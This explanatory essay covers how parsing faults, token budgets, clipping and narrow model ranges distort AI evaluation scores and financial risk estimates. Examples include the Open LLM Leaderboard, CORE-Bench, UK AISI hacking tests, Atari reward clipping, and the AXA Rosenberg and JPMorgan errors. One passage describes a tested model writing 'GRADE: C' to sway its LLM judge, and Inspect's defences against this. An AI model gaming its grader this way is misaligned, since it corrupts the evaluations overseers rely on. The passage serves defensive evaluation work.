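The Open LLM Leaderboard, which compared openly available models, ran on the lm-evaluation-harness, according to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12*. Its mathematics test had 1,324 hard problems, and models had to finish each answer with a set sentence that ended "I hope it is correct." Many models used other words. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, replaced the code that read the answers and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. On average, models got credit for 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. The old code had also misjudged some answers it could read, such as marking 0.333333 wrong when the reference was 1/3.

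The old code scored models 4.66 points too low on average, but the error varied widely between models, so adding 4.66 points to every score would have left most of the errors in place. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled with the new code, because these models usually put the final answer in a box, using a formatting command that the old code couldn't read. Some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

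Scores on a small benchmark can move much further. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Kapoor (2025) reports three scores for Claude Opus 4.5. The model scored 42% with the benchmark's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and 78% with another scaffold, Claude Code. The second score rose to 95% after the researchers re-graded eight tasks as correct and removed one that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows both the automatic and the corrected score. The test has 45 tasks, so each is worth 2.2 points, and the eight re-graded tasks are enough to explain nearly all of the rise from 78% to 95%.

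Some of the faults came from an accepted range that was too narrow. The benchmark's designers had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. For three runs, that interval is the average plus or minus about five standard deviations. When all three runs produced exactly the same number, the standard deviation was zero and the interval shrank to a single point. The grader then rejected correct answers because of tiny rounding differences.

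Nobody noticed the grading faults while agents were weak. The best score was around 20% when the researchers built the benchmark, and an agent that can't get the code to run never produces a result for the grader to reject over rounding. Opus 4.5 got the code to run on nearly every task, so most of the failures the automatic grader still reported were grading errors. Graders for dangerous-capability tests could likewise seem reliable on weak models and become less reliable as models approach the threshold.

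Changing the scaffold made a bigger difference than the re-grading, 36 points compared with 17, but it doesn't always help. An older model, Opus 4.1, scored 51% with the standard scaffold and 42% with Claude Code.

Evaluators can measure how much of a failure rate comes from formatting by grading the same responses twice. The lm-evaluation-harness can apply several filters to one set of responses and report a score for each. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes a similar check for a medical benchmark, whose published scores count an answer only if it appears between two specified tags. A second program uses a language model to find the answer wherever it appears. The difference between the two scores is the part of the failure rate due to formatting.

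### How success rises with the token budget

Until recently, evaluators had good reason to think a larger budget wouldn't change results much, because most agents got stuck early and stayed stuck. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that this began to change with models released in November 2025. UK AISI and the security company Irregular each ran agents on their own private hacking tasks. UK AISI set a limit of 50 million tokens, and Irregular set a limit of 1,000 turns. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

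UK AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points for each of the 4.6 doublings. If a model had to stay below 20% to pass, this one would pass at 10 million tokens, with a rate of about 17%, but fail at 20 million, with about 23%.

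In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect extends beyond hacking. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. When a conversation grew too long, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the agent could continue. The table compares success at the usual budget, or the top of the usual range, with success at the study's maximum.

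| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Maximum (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

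The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. UK AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability* (2026), starts the comparison at 1 million tokens, and performance on these two benchmarks rises by about 25% by 10 million. HealthBench is a real exception, since its budget grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect. A tight limit therefore doesn't always hide better performance.

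The two large gains should be read with some caution, because they varied widely between models and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The method was also generous. An agent could submit up to 999 answers, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half the runs, the agent also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without. Someone who asks a model an open research question can't give such feedback. This objection is weaker for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

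McFadyen and colleagues also give a simple test of whether a budget was large enough. Let *y*(*B*) be the success rate, in percent, at the maximum budget *B*, and *y*(*B*/2) the rate at half of it. The growth that remains at the limit is

*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a curve as nearly flat if *g* is below 1. If a model solves 60% of tasks within 25 million tokens and 63% within 50 million, *g* is 3/0.301, or about 10, and the 63% is best read as "at least 63%". On UK AISI's set of short hacking exercises, all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

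A fixed budget cuts off long tasks first. In the follow-up, UK AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person a minute uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task uses millions, and a week-long task uses billions. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

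The token limit greatly affects estimates of the longest hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For the best current models, UK AISI's estimate rises from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. The trend across the past year's models is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. The statistical fit treats success rates as censored by the token limit.

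### Why these errors usually make a model look safer

Token limits, refusals, unreadable answers and crashes scored as incorrect all lower the score on a test of dangerous abilities, so averaging over many runs doesn't cancel them out as it would random errors.

People are also less likely to find errors that lower scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Hugging Face began investigating its mathematics scores because Qwen models scored far below what their developers had reported. The researcher Nicholas Carlini contacted the CORE-Bench team after getting much better results with Claude Code. Model developers want high scores on these benchmarks and have reason to complain about low ones. A developer whose model scores low on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge has no such reason, because the low score makes the model easier to release.

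The error reverses direction when the test rewards good behaviour. One of UK AISI's sample grading templates marks an answer correct if the model corrects a user's false belief instead of flattering the user. If a parser can't read such an answer and scores it as incorrect, the model looks worse than it is.

Graders can also credit successes that never happened. Kapoor mentions that TauBench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successful. Until 6 October 2026, two of Inspect's scorers gave a perfect score when standardizing the reference answer's text left it empty, according to UK AISI. A tested model can also try to influence its judge by writing "GRADE: C", the grade for a correct answer, in its response. Inspect therefore reads only the last grade in the judge's reply and marks the start and end of the tested model's text with a random code that the model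 can't predict.

In a test of dangerous abilities, a false success raises a false alarm, which can delay a release and waste staff time. But the alarm gives people a reason to read the transcript, where they would probably find the mistake. A false success does more harm in a test of safeguards. If a grader counts empty responses as safe, a broken model that never answers gets a perfect score, and nobody has an obvious reason to look further. Checking only failures will miss this error, so reviewers should also read a sample of the successes.

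### Why evaluators still need budgets

A high token limit can make a large evaluation expensive even when each run is cheap. At UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, hacking runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. McFadyen and colleagues' data on short hacking exercises cover ten models, each run five times on 71 tasks. At $10 each, those 3,550 runs would cost about $35,500.

A fixed budget lets evaluators measure how fast models are improving under equal conditions. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that UK AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens in one series of hacking tests so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models would succeed so often that UK AISI couldn't estimate the length of task at which they start to fail. Even with it, according to UK AISI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had near-100% success on the longest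 tasks. Tests with a fixed budget like this can't show how much a model could do for a well-funded attacker.

Budgets can also be realistic, since attackers pay for tokens too. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at small budgets show what people with few resources could do. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that will not succeed. UK AISI suggests looking for the budget where the cost per success is lowest.

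The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good guide to what an attack would cost, but it can be too small for a safety test. Suppose runs cost $2 on average with a small budget and succeed 10% of the time, while runs with a large budget cost $10 and succeed 18% of the time. The small budget looks better because it costs $20 per success, compared with about $56 for the large one. But if only the longer runs can break into some servers, an attacker targeting one of those servers will need the large budget, and $56 is unlikely to deter them. Token prices are also falling, so a budget that seems unrealistic when evaluators test a model may become affordable while people are still using it.

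## Clipped and wrongly scaled values

Clipping is applied to values after a program has measured them, whereas a token budget changes how long an agent works. Clipping is easy to dismiss because it usually affects very few values, but those values can make up most of the expected loss (the average loss per case, including rare disasters).

### How much a cap removes from an average

Suppose every mistake an AI agent makes costs at least $1, and the probability that it costs more than *x* dollars is *x*⁻ᵃ. The costs then follow a Pareto distribution, a common model for insurance claims and other quantities with a few very large values. Very large values are more common when *a* is smaller.

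One way to find the mean is to add up the cost dollar by dollar. Every mistake costs a first dollar, which adds 1 to the mean. Each later dollar counts only for mistakes that cost that much, so it adds the probability of getting that far. From $1 up to a cap *c*, these contributions add up to the area under the curve *x*⁻ᵃ, which is (1 − *c*¹⁻ᵃ)/(*a* − 1). If a tool records every cost above *c* as *c*, the mean it reports is

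1 + (1 − *c*¹⁻ᵃ)/(*a* − 1).

Without a cap, and with *a* above 1, the term *c*¹⁻ᵃ shrinks to zero and the mean is *a*/(*a* − 1).

When *a* = 1.5, the true mean is 1.5/0.5 = $3. With a cap of $100, the term *c*¹⁻ᵃ is 100 to the power −0.5, or 0.1, so the capped mean is 1 + 0.9/0.5 = $2.80. When *a* = 1.1, the true mean is 1.1/0.1 = $11. With the same cap, the term is about 0.631, so the capped mean is 1 + 0.369/0.1 = $4.69.

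Dropping the costs above $100 lowers the mean more than capping them does. With *a* = 1.1, 0.63% of mistakes cost more than $100, and at $100 each they contribute $0.63 to the capped mean. The other 99.37% contribute $4.06, so their average is $4.09.

| | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mistakes above $100 | 0.1% | 0.63% |
| True mean | $3.00 | $11.00 |
| Mean after clipping at $100 | $2.80 | $4.69 |
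| Mean after dropping costs above $100 | $2.70 | $4.09 |
| Part of the mean that clipping removes | 6.7% | 57% |

Clipping lowers the mean by the share of values above the cap multiplied by their average excess over it. For a Pareto distribution with a cap *c* of $100, the average excess is *c*/(*a* − 1), which is $200 when *a* = 1.5 and $1,000 when *a* = 1.1. After clipping, a tool can still count how many values reached the cap, but it no longer has the amounts by which they exceeded it.

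We therefore can't tell how much is missing from the share of clipped values alone. Suppose three tools each clip 0.1% of their values. If *a* is 3, the cap is at $10 and clipping removes 0.3% of the mean. If *a* is 1.5, the cap is at $100 and clipping removes 6.7%. If *a* is 1.1, the cap is at about $534 and clipping removes 49%. If *a* is 1, the true mean is infinite, but a cap of $100 produces an ordinary-looking mean of $5.61.

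The mean is hard to estimate even from uncapped costs. With *a* = 1.1, the costliest one in 1,000 mistakes account for 53% of the mean, so the average of 1,000 uncapped costs will usually fall well short of $11 too. An analyst can fit a Pareto distribution instead, but a fit to 1,000 values leaves *a* uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction, so the mean could be anywhere from about $7 to $34. Still, the uncapped record would typically include a mistake that cost several hundred dollars, which would alert the analyst to extreme costs that the capped record hides.

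### Removing outliers before averaging

Analysts often remove outliers before averaging. One common rule is to drop every value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Suppose 999 of an agent's runs cost $10 each and one costs $50,000. The average is about $60 per run, but it falls to $10 when the expensive run is dropped under this rule.

This rule also behaves differently in small and large tests. Among ten or fewer values, none can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, because a single huge value also inflates the standard deviation. A developer who tries the code on a pilot test of ten runs will therefore see it keep a disastrous result that it would remove from a test of 1,000.

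Another rule drops the top 1% and the bottom 1% of values. Costs have a lower limit near zero and often no upper limit, so nearly all the money this rule removes comes from the top. In the Pareto example with *a* = 1.1, it lowers the mean from $11 to $3.83.

### Limits on probabilities

Forecasting tools often limit the probabilities that people can enter. Metaculus, a forecasting website, accepts values from 0.1% to 99.9%.

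Suppose the lowest probability a risk tool accepts is 1%. An expert who puts the chance of a disaster at 0.01% has to enter 1%, which is 100 times higher. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the tool records an expected loss of $10 million instead of $100,000. A second expert who puts the chance at 0.001% and a third who puts it at 1% also enter 1%, so the tool can't distinguish estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000.

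A 1% floor exaggerates smaller risks and can also hide large increases in them. If new evidence raises an expert's estimate from 0.001% to 0.5%, a 500-fold increase, the recorded figure stays at 1%.

Exaggerated probabilities can add up when a tool combines many risks. If 100 independent disasters each have a 0.01% probability, the chance of at least one is about 1%. A tool that raises each probability to a 1% minimum would put that chance at about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Ceilings distort near-certainties in the same way. Under a 99% ceiling, a safeguard that works 99.99% of the time appears to fail once in 100 uses instead of once in 10,000.

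A floor has a good purpose in scoring, however. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site's Baseline score is a rescaled logarithm, on which a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. For a yes-or-no question, this means a score of

100 × (1 + log₂ *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The best possible score is +99.9 and the worst is −897, and both follow from the limits of 99.9% and 0.1%. Without limits, a forecaster who gave 0.01% to an event that then happened would score −1,229. One who gave it 0% would score minus infinity, and no number of later successes could make up for that.

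The floor barely lowers careful forecasters' scores. Someone who thinks an event has a 0.01% chance but has to enter 0.1% loses only 0.13 points if it doesn't happen. The floor is therefore reasonable for ranking forecasters, but poorly suited to readers who want to multiply the forecast by a very large loss.

Code that scores AI models' predictions often sets a very low floor on probabilities to prevent a crash. If the floor is 10⁻¹⁵, a model that gives the right answer zero probability receives a penalty of 34.5, the natural logarithm of 10¹⁵. If the floor is 10⁻⁷, the penalty is 16.1. The penalty for the most overconfident mistakes therefore depends on which floor the programmer chose.

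### Reward clipping in early Atari agents

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so clipping the reward changes what it learns to do. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes an agent that learned seven Atari games with the same settings. Because scores varied greatly between games, the researchers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. This limited the size of the corrections to the agent's neural network, which made it easier to use one learning rate (the setting that controls how far each correction goes) for several games. The researchers acknowledged that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

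*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) gives maximum scores for different games, ranging from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Rewards also vary widely within games. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a cherry 100, and *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that clipping turns both into 1. A ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but after clipping, an agent gains more from two dots, worth 20 points in total, than from that ghost.

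van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, tested an alternative called Pop-Art on 57 Atari games. Pop-Art keeps a running estimate of the average and spread of the values the network has to predict, and rescales them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Whenever the scale changes, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions, converted back into points, stay the same. The rescaled values still have a bound, ±100 at one setting, but the program stores the scale and can recover the original values.

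The experiment confirmed that the original researchers had a real problem to solve. Across all but the most extreme 5% of games, the typical size of the corrections varied by a factor of more than a million with neither clipping nor Pop-Art, almost 10,000 with clipping, and less than 100 with Pop-Art.

In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping made a ghost worth no more than a dot, and the clipped agent scored lower than the Pop-Art agent, which learned to hunt ghosts. But clipping helped in some games, such as Time Pilot. There, the Pop-Art agent rushed to shoot a valuable mothership and move on to the next level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and earned more points in the long run. van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents' short planning horizon of about a dozen seconds. Pop-Art did at least as well in 32 of the 57 games. Its median gain was 0.4%, which alone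 would suggest that clipping made almost no difference, but its mean gain was 34%.

Clipping worked well partly because of the games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, suits the design of many Atari games. This approach is much less suitable when a single event matters more than thousands of others. An agent trained with clipped penalties receives the same penalty for deleting a database as for making a formatting error, so it has no more reason to avoid one than the other.

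Later agents often compressed large values instead of clipping them. Apart from a small extra term, the usual formula turns a positive value *z* into √(*z* + 1) − 1, so 10 becomes 2.3, 100 becomes 9.0 and 1,600 becomes 39. The agent applies this formula to its estimates of total future reward. Large values shrink a lot but keep their order, and the agent can reverse the calculation. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as the dominant method for training on unclipped Atari rewards.

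The Atari researchers clipped rewards only in training and tested their agents on the real game scores, so they could measure how much clipping hurt performance. If they had clipped the test scores too, an agent that ignored ghosts could have looked as good as one that hunted them.

### A missing conversion at AXA Rosenberg

A scaling error multiplies values by the wrong factor. It can affect every value instead of only the largest, and it is harder to notice because it doesn't make readings cluster at a limit. Interactive Brokers' margin cap let customers take on too much risk when the price was near zero, but a scaling error can do so at any price.

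AXA Rosenberg, an investment group, used a computer model to choose shares for its clients, largely without human involvement. *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), an order settling a case brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes an error in this model. The group neither admitted nor denied the findings. One part of the model, the Risk Model, estimated risks specific to one company and "common factor" risks that affect many companies at once, such as a slump in the oil industry. Another part, the Optimizer, weighed these risks against expected returns and recommended a portfolio.

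In April 2007, the group introduced a new Risk Model. Some of its components gave risk in decimals and others in percentages, so the Optimizer had to convert the decimals to percentages before comparing the two. The code that two programmers wrote to link the programs didn't do this properly, so the Optimizer gave far too little weight to common factor risks.

In a simplified example, a portfolio has an industry risk of 15% and a company-specific risk of 5%. The two risks are independent and measured as standard deviations, so the combined risk is √(15² + 5²), or 15.8%. If the industry risk is entered as 0.15 and the program treats it as 0.15%, it calculates a combined risk of √(0.15² + 5²), or 5.0%. Doubling the industry risk would barely change this figure, so the program would do almost nothing to avoid putting too much money into one industry.

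Before the group found the error, clients complained about poor returns and about having too much money in certain industries. The faulty part of the model should have limited that concentration. The group had run simulations before introducing the new version, but the simulations did not reveal the error, and nobody had independently checked the programmers' work. An employee found it in June 2009, more than two years later, when a comparison between the existing Risk Model and its planned replacement gave unexpected results.

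The employee wanted to fix the error immediately. A senior official told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet and wait for the new Risk Model. InvestmentNews' *Barr Rosenberg barred from securities biz for life* identifies the official as Barr Rosenberg. Meanwhile, the group blamed market volatility for its poor results and told one client that the common factor controls were working. It corrected the error in the US portfolios in September 2009 and in the others by early November, but didn't tell clients about it until 15 April 2010, after the SEC had announced an inspection.

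A consulting firm estimated that the error had cost 608 of the group's 1,421 portfolios about $217 million, an average of roughly $357,000 each. The group agreed to repay the money, pay a $25 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including how it documented errors and changes in its code. The penalty was in large part for concealing the error, since the SEC found that some clients had kept losing money after the group could have corrected the model.

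### A halved rate of change at JPMorgan

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in 20. In 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office used a new VaR model for a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers default. The portfolio lost $6.2 billion, and the bank's task force published its investigation in January 2013.

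*The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) quotes the appendix that describes the model. The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data between them. The bank's Model Review Group noticed this and several other problems, but approved the model and said that the bank should automate it.

One step measured how much a rate had changed from one date to the next. The modeler meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet "divided by their sum instead". The sum is twice the average, so every result was half what it should have been. If a rate rose from 4% to 5%, the spreadsheet gave 1/9, or 11%, instead of 1/4.5, or 22%. The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR.

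The intended formula also had a limit, because for positive rates the change divided by the average can never exceed 2. A rate that rises from 1% to 100% has increased 100-fold, but the formula gives 99/50.5, or 1.96. Dividing by the sum lowers this maximum to 1. This compression hardly matters for ordinary daily changes, but it is severe in the market crises that a risk model should help a bank prepare for.

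The effect of the spreadsheet error alone is hard to measure. When JPMorgan returned to its old method, the unit's VaR for the first quarter of 2012 rose from $67 million to $129 million, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. The two models also differed in other ways, so the error may explain only part of the increase. A correct VaR would have shown managers a much riskier portfolio, but it wouldn't have predicted a $6.2 billion loss, because VaR doesn't measure how large the rare losses beyond it can be.

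The Model Review Group found the error only after the losses, when it re-examined the model and discovered that nobody had automated it. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) describes the aftermath. The bank replaced the unit's senior managers, took back as much pay as it could from those most directly involved and changed how it oversees models. Its board cut chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay for the year from $23 million to $11.5 million and approved more systematic reports to directors on model risk. The bank also accepted orders from two federal regulators to make further changes.

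In both cases a wrong factor produced believable numbers, so a simple range check wouldn't have caught the error. A volatility of 11% is as plausible as one of 22%. An analyst who learns the correct factor can repair wrongly scaled records, but clipped values can't be recovered unless the originals still exist.

### When clipping is justified

Clipping is useful when an extreme number would stop a calculation or make training unstable. Setting a minimum probability prevents infinite penalties, and clipping rewards helped a single learning rate work across many Atari games. A program can clip the copy it uses for the calculation and store the original value.

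A cap can also describe a real limit. If a bank blocks an agent's card after $100 of spending, a model of card spending should stop at $100. The analyst should check that the limit holds in practice and that it covers the whole loss, since an agent with a $100 card can still delete a database.

Clipping also works well for estimating a typical value. A cap above the median doesn't change the median, so in the Pareto example with *a* = 1.1, half of all mistakes cost less than about $1.88 with or without a $100 cap. A capped mean also varies much less between samples than an ordinary mean, which helps a developer check whether a new version of an agent usually makes cheaper mistakes.

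That steadiness can mislead someone who needs the expected loss. With 1,000 mistakes, a cap of $100 and *a* = 1.5, the capped mean is $2.80, with a 95% margin of error of about $0.33. The interval runs from $2.47 to $3.13 and includes the true mean of $3. With *a* = 1.1, the margin is about $0.67, which still looks precise, but the interval runs from $4.02 to $5.36, well below the true mean of $11.

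## Default ranges and model forms that exclude extremes

A risk model can rule out an extreme result before anyone collects data. Every probability distribution has a *support*, the set of values it allows. A designer can narrow the support on purpose, by entering a minimum and a maximum, or without noticing, by choosing a formula that works only for positive numbers.

Later evidence can't bring back what the support leaves out. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing evidence *E* is

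*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*E*),

so if *P*(*H*) starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever the evidence.

Suppose a designer assumes that an AI agent's failure rate lies between 0% and 10%, with every value in that range equally likely. If the agent then fails 30 of 100 runs, the model estimates a failure rate of 9.6%. If it fails 300 of 1,000 runs, the estimate is 9.96%, with a much smaller margin of error, so more data makes the wrong estimate look more certain. An estimate this close to the limit of its range is a warning sign, but readers can recognize it only if they know the limit.

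### Option prices when oil fell below zero

An option on an oil futures contract gives its holder the right to buy or sell the contract at a set price, called the strike. Exchanges value options every day to work out how much margin traders must deposit. The usual formula, which the economist Fischer Black published in 1976, gives the value of a right to buy as

*C* = e^(−*rT*) × [*F* × N(*d*₁) − *K* × N(*d*₂)],

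*d*₁ = [ln(*F*/*K*) + σ²*T*/2] / (σ√*T*) and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − σ√*T*.

Here *F* is the futures price, *K* the strike, *T* the time left in years, *r* the interest rate and σ the volatility. N(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With a positive strike, the logarithm ln(*F*/*K*) exists only if the futures price is above zero, so the formula is undefined at a price of minus $37.63 and a strike of $10.

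Black's formula fails at zero because it treats the logarithm of the future price as normally distributed, and only positive numbers have logarithms. It therefore assigned negative prices zero probability even when oil was at $60.

An older formula, from the French mathematician Louis Bachelier, treats the price itself as normally distributed:

*C* = e^(−*rT*) × [(*F* − *K*) × N(*d*) + *s* × φ(*d*)], with *d* = (*F* − *K*)/*s*.

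Here *s* is the standard deviation, in dollars, of the price change until the option expires, and φ is the height of the normal curve. Subtraction works for positive and negative numbers, so prices and strikes can both be negative.

Suppose oil costs $10 and *s* is $5. In Bachelier's model, the price has a 2.3% chance of ending below zero. If we ignore interest, the right to sell oil at a strike of zero is worth about 4 cents a barrel in that model, or $42 for a contract of 1,000 barrels, but nothing in Black's model.

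CME Group's clearing house already used Bachelier's formula for options on the difference between two prices, which is often negative. On 8 April, CME Clearing (2020) set out the conditions for extending the formula to ordinary oil options. It might switch if US benchmark crude for any month settled between $8 and $11 a barrel, and would switch for the following trade date, after one day's notice, if any month settled below $8. Gasoline and heating oil had similar thresholds, at 20 and 30 cents a gallon.

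This plan suited a gradual decline, but the May contract fell from $18.27, well above both thresholds, to minus $37.63 in one trading day. The next day, 21 April, CME Clearing's *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (2020) announced the change for about 60 oil and fuel products. The change took effect with the end-of-day margin calculation on 22 April, a day after the May contract expired.

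The switch didn't help brokers whose software rejected negative prices, and it didn't cover every CME product. CME moved four options on European natural gas to Bachelier's formula only on 26 May, according to CME Clearing's *Valuation Model Change for Four Natural Gas Option Products* (2020). Other companies had to change their own tools. The trading-software firm CQG (2021) added the formula in its 2021 version, after CME had stopped using it for these products.

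Bachelier's formula also makes large moves very unlikely. Even with a standard deviation of $5 a day, the $55.90 fall on 20 April was more than 11 standard deviations, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10²⁸ under a normal distribution. The new formula could value an option after the crash, but it would have given almost no warning of the crash.

On 31 August, CME returned to its earlier models, which assign negative prices zero probability, as CME Clearing's *Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology* (2020) had announced. This is defensible when oil is expensive. At $40, with a standard deviation of $5, even Bachelier's formula, which allows negative prices, puts their probability below one in a quadrillion. But excluding them is safe only if somebody switches models in time, and in April the price fell too fast for the rule that governed the switch.

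### What mortgage ratings assumed about house prices

Before 2008, banks pooled home loans and sold bonds backed by the borrowers' payments. Investors in the lowest-ranked bonds took the first losses, and those in bonds rated AAA took the last. To decide how much protection the top bonds needed, credit-rating agencies estimated how much a pool could lose. Those losses depended heavily on house prices, because a borrower in trouble can usually sell or refinance a house that has gained value, but not one worth less than the loan.

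First-hand accounts of the models at Fitch and Moody's differ from the popular story that the rating agencies' software couldn't accept a negative number for house-price growth.

In *Absence of Fear*, a speech given on 28 June 2007, the fund manager Robert Rodriguez (2007) described a call that Fitch held for investors on 22 March. Fitch said that its model depended mainly on borrowers' credit scores and on house prices rising by a low or mid single-digit percentage a year, as they had for 50 years. When a colleague of Rodriguez asked what would happen if prices stayed flat for a long time, Fitch answered that the model would start to break down, and that it would break down completely if prices fell by 1% to 2% for a long time. Asked how far up the ratings a 2% decline would do harm, Fitch said that it might affect the AA or AAA bonds.

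This is one participant's report rather than a transcript, and Rodriguez had a point to make, since his firm had sold similar bonds and he was urging caution. But he gave the speech before the worst of the crisis, so he wasn't fitting the story to later events. A later statement by his firm, FPA, confirms the speech's title and date. "Break down" could mean that the software would fail or that the ratings would be wrong. The answer about AAA bonds suggests the second meaning, so Rodriguez's account is poor evidence that nobody could enter a falling price.

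The speech also shows how a model's inputs can stay in their normal range while the risk grows. Rodriguez cited a study of Alt-A loans, which were made to borrowers with good credit scores but often little proof of income. Between 1998 and 2006, the share of these loans that allowed interest-only payments rose from 0.1% to 35.6%, while the average credit score hardly changed.

The FCIC, the US government commission that investigated the financial crisis, interviewed Roger Stein, who led the development of Moody's model for subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit). The model simulated 1,250 economic scenarios for each pool of loans, some with falling house prices. Moody's took the highest loss from these scenarios and more than doubled it. Analysts started from this figure and made further adjustments to decide how much protection the top bonds needed.

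Suppose the worst simulated loss was 10% and the factor was 2.2. Holders of lower-ranked bonds would then absorb losses up to 22% of the pool. If the pool lost 30%, investors in the top bonds would lose the remaining 8 points, or about a tenth of their money.

Moody's had chosen the factor to match its analysts' views because, Stein said, the historical data gave no guidance on extreme losses. Losses calculated from history alone looked too low to the analysts even on average, so Moody's adjusted the model to raise them. Stein added that even with data from the crisis included, a purely historical model couldn't produce large enough extreme losses. Moody's model therefore assigned some probability to falling prices, but the severity of its worst case depended on what the analysts thought plausible.

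According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee's report, analysts at Moody's and its rival S&P knew that house prices were unsustainable, and both agencies publicly warned about the mortgage market as early as 2003. They still kept giving inflated ratings until July 2007. One Moody's managing director later asked why the agency hadn't foreseen that prices would fall after rising, and suggested incompetence, greed or "a little bit of both." The agencies earned a fee for each rating, so they might have given the same ratings even if their models had allowed for a wider range of house prices.

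### Minimum and maximum fields

Expert surveys about AI risk can repeat this problem by asking for a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*, which a program then turns into a distribution. In a triangular distribution, the probability density rises in a straight line from *a* to *m*, then falls in a straight line to *b*. Its mean is (*a* + *m* + *b*)/3. A PERT distribution is a smooth curve over the same range with a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. Both give zero probability to any value below *a* or above *b*.

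People who fill in such forms often have a less absolute range in mind, such as one they are 90% sure of. Suppose an expert puts the 5th percentile of the damage from a type of cyberattack at $1 million and the 95th at $100 million, and the logarithm of the damage follows a normal distribution. The most likely value is then about $1.4 million. The table shows what happens if the expert enters 1, 1.4 and 100 in the three fields.

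| | Expert's belief | PERT | Triangular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean damage | $26.6 million | $17.8 million | $34.1 million |
| 95th percentile | $100 million | $46 million | $78 million |
| Chance of more than $100 million | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of more than $1 billion | 0.05% | 0 | 0 |

The form removes the 10% of outcomes that the expert placed outside the range. The lowest 5% hardly matter, but the highest 5% account for 40% of the expert's expected damage. The triangular distribution is especially misleading because its mean is higher than the expert's, so it looks cautious even though it gives a billion-dollar attack zero probability.

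The more inputs a model has, the more likely it is that at least one true value falls outside its range. If ten independent inputs each have a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value, the chance that all ten ranges do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In the other 65% of cases, the model assigns zero probability to at least one true value.

Forecasting questions can have closed ranges too. If a question about the number of people harmed by AI in a year has a scale that stops at 10,000, a forecaster who expects a 10% chance of more has to put that 10% below the limit. If the true number is 300,000, the organizers can clip it to 10,000 for scoring or cancel the question. Canceling removes the extreme case from the forecasters' record.

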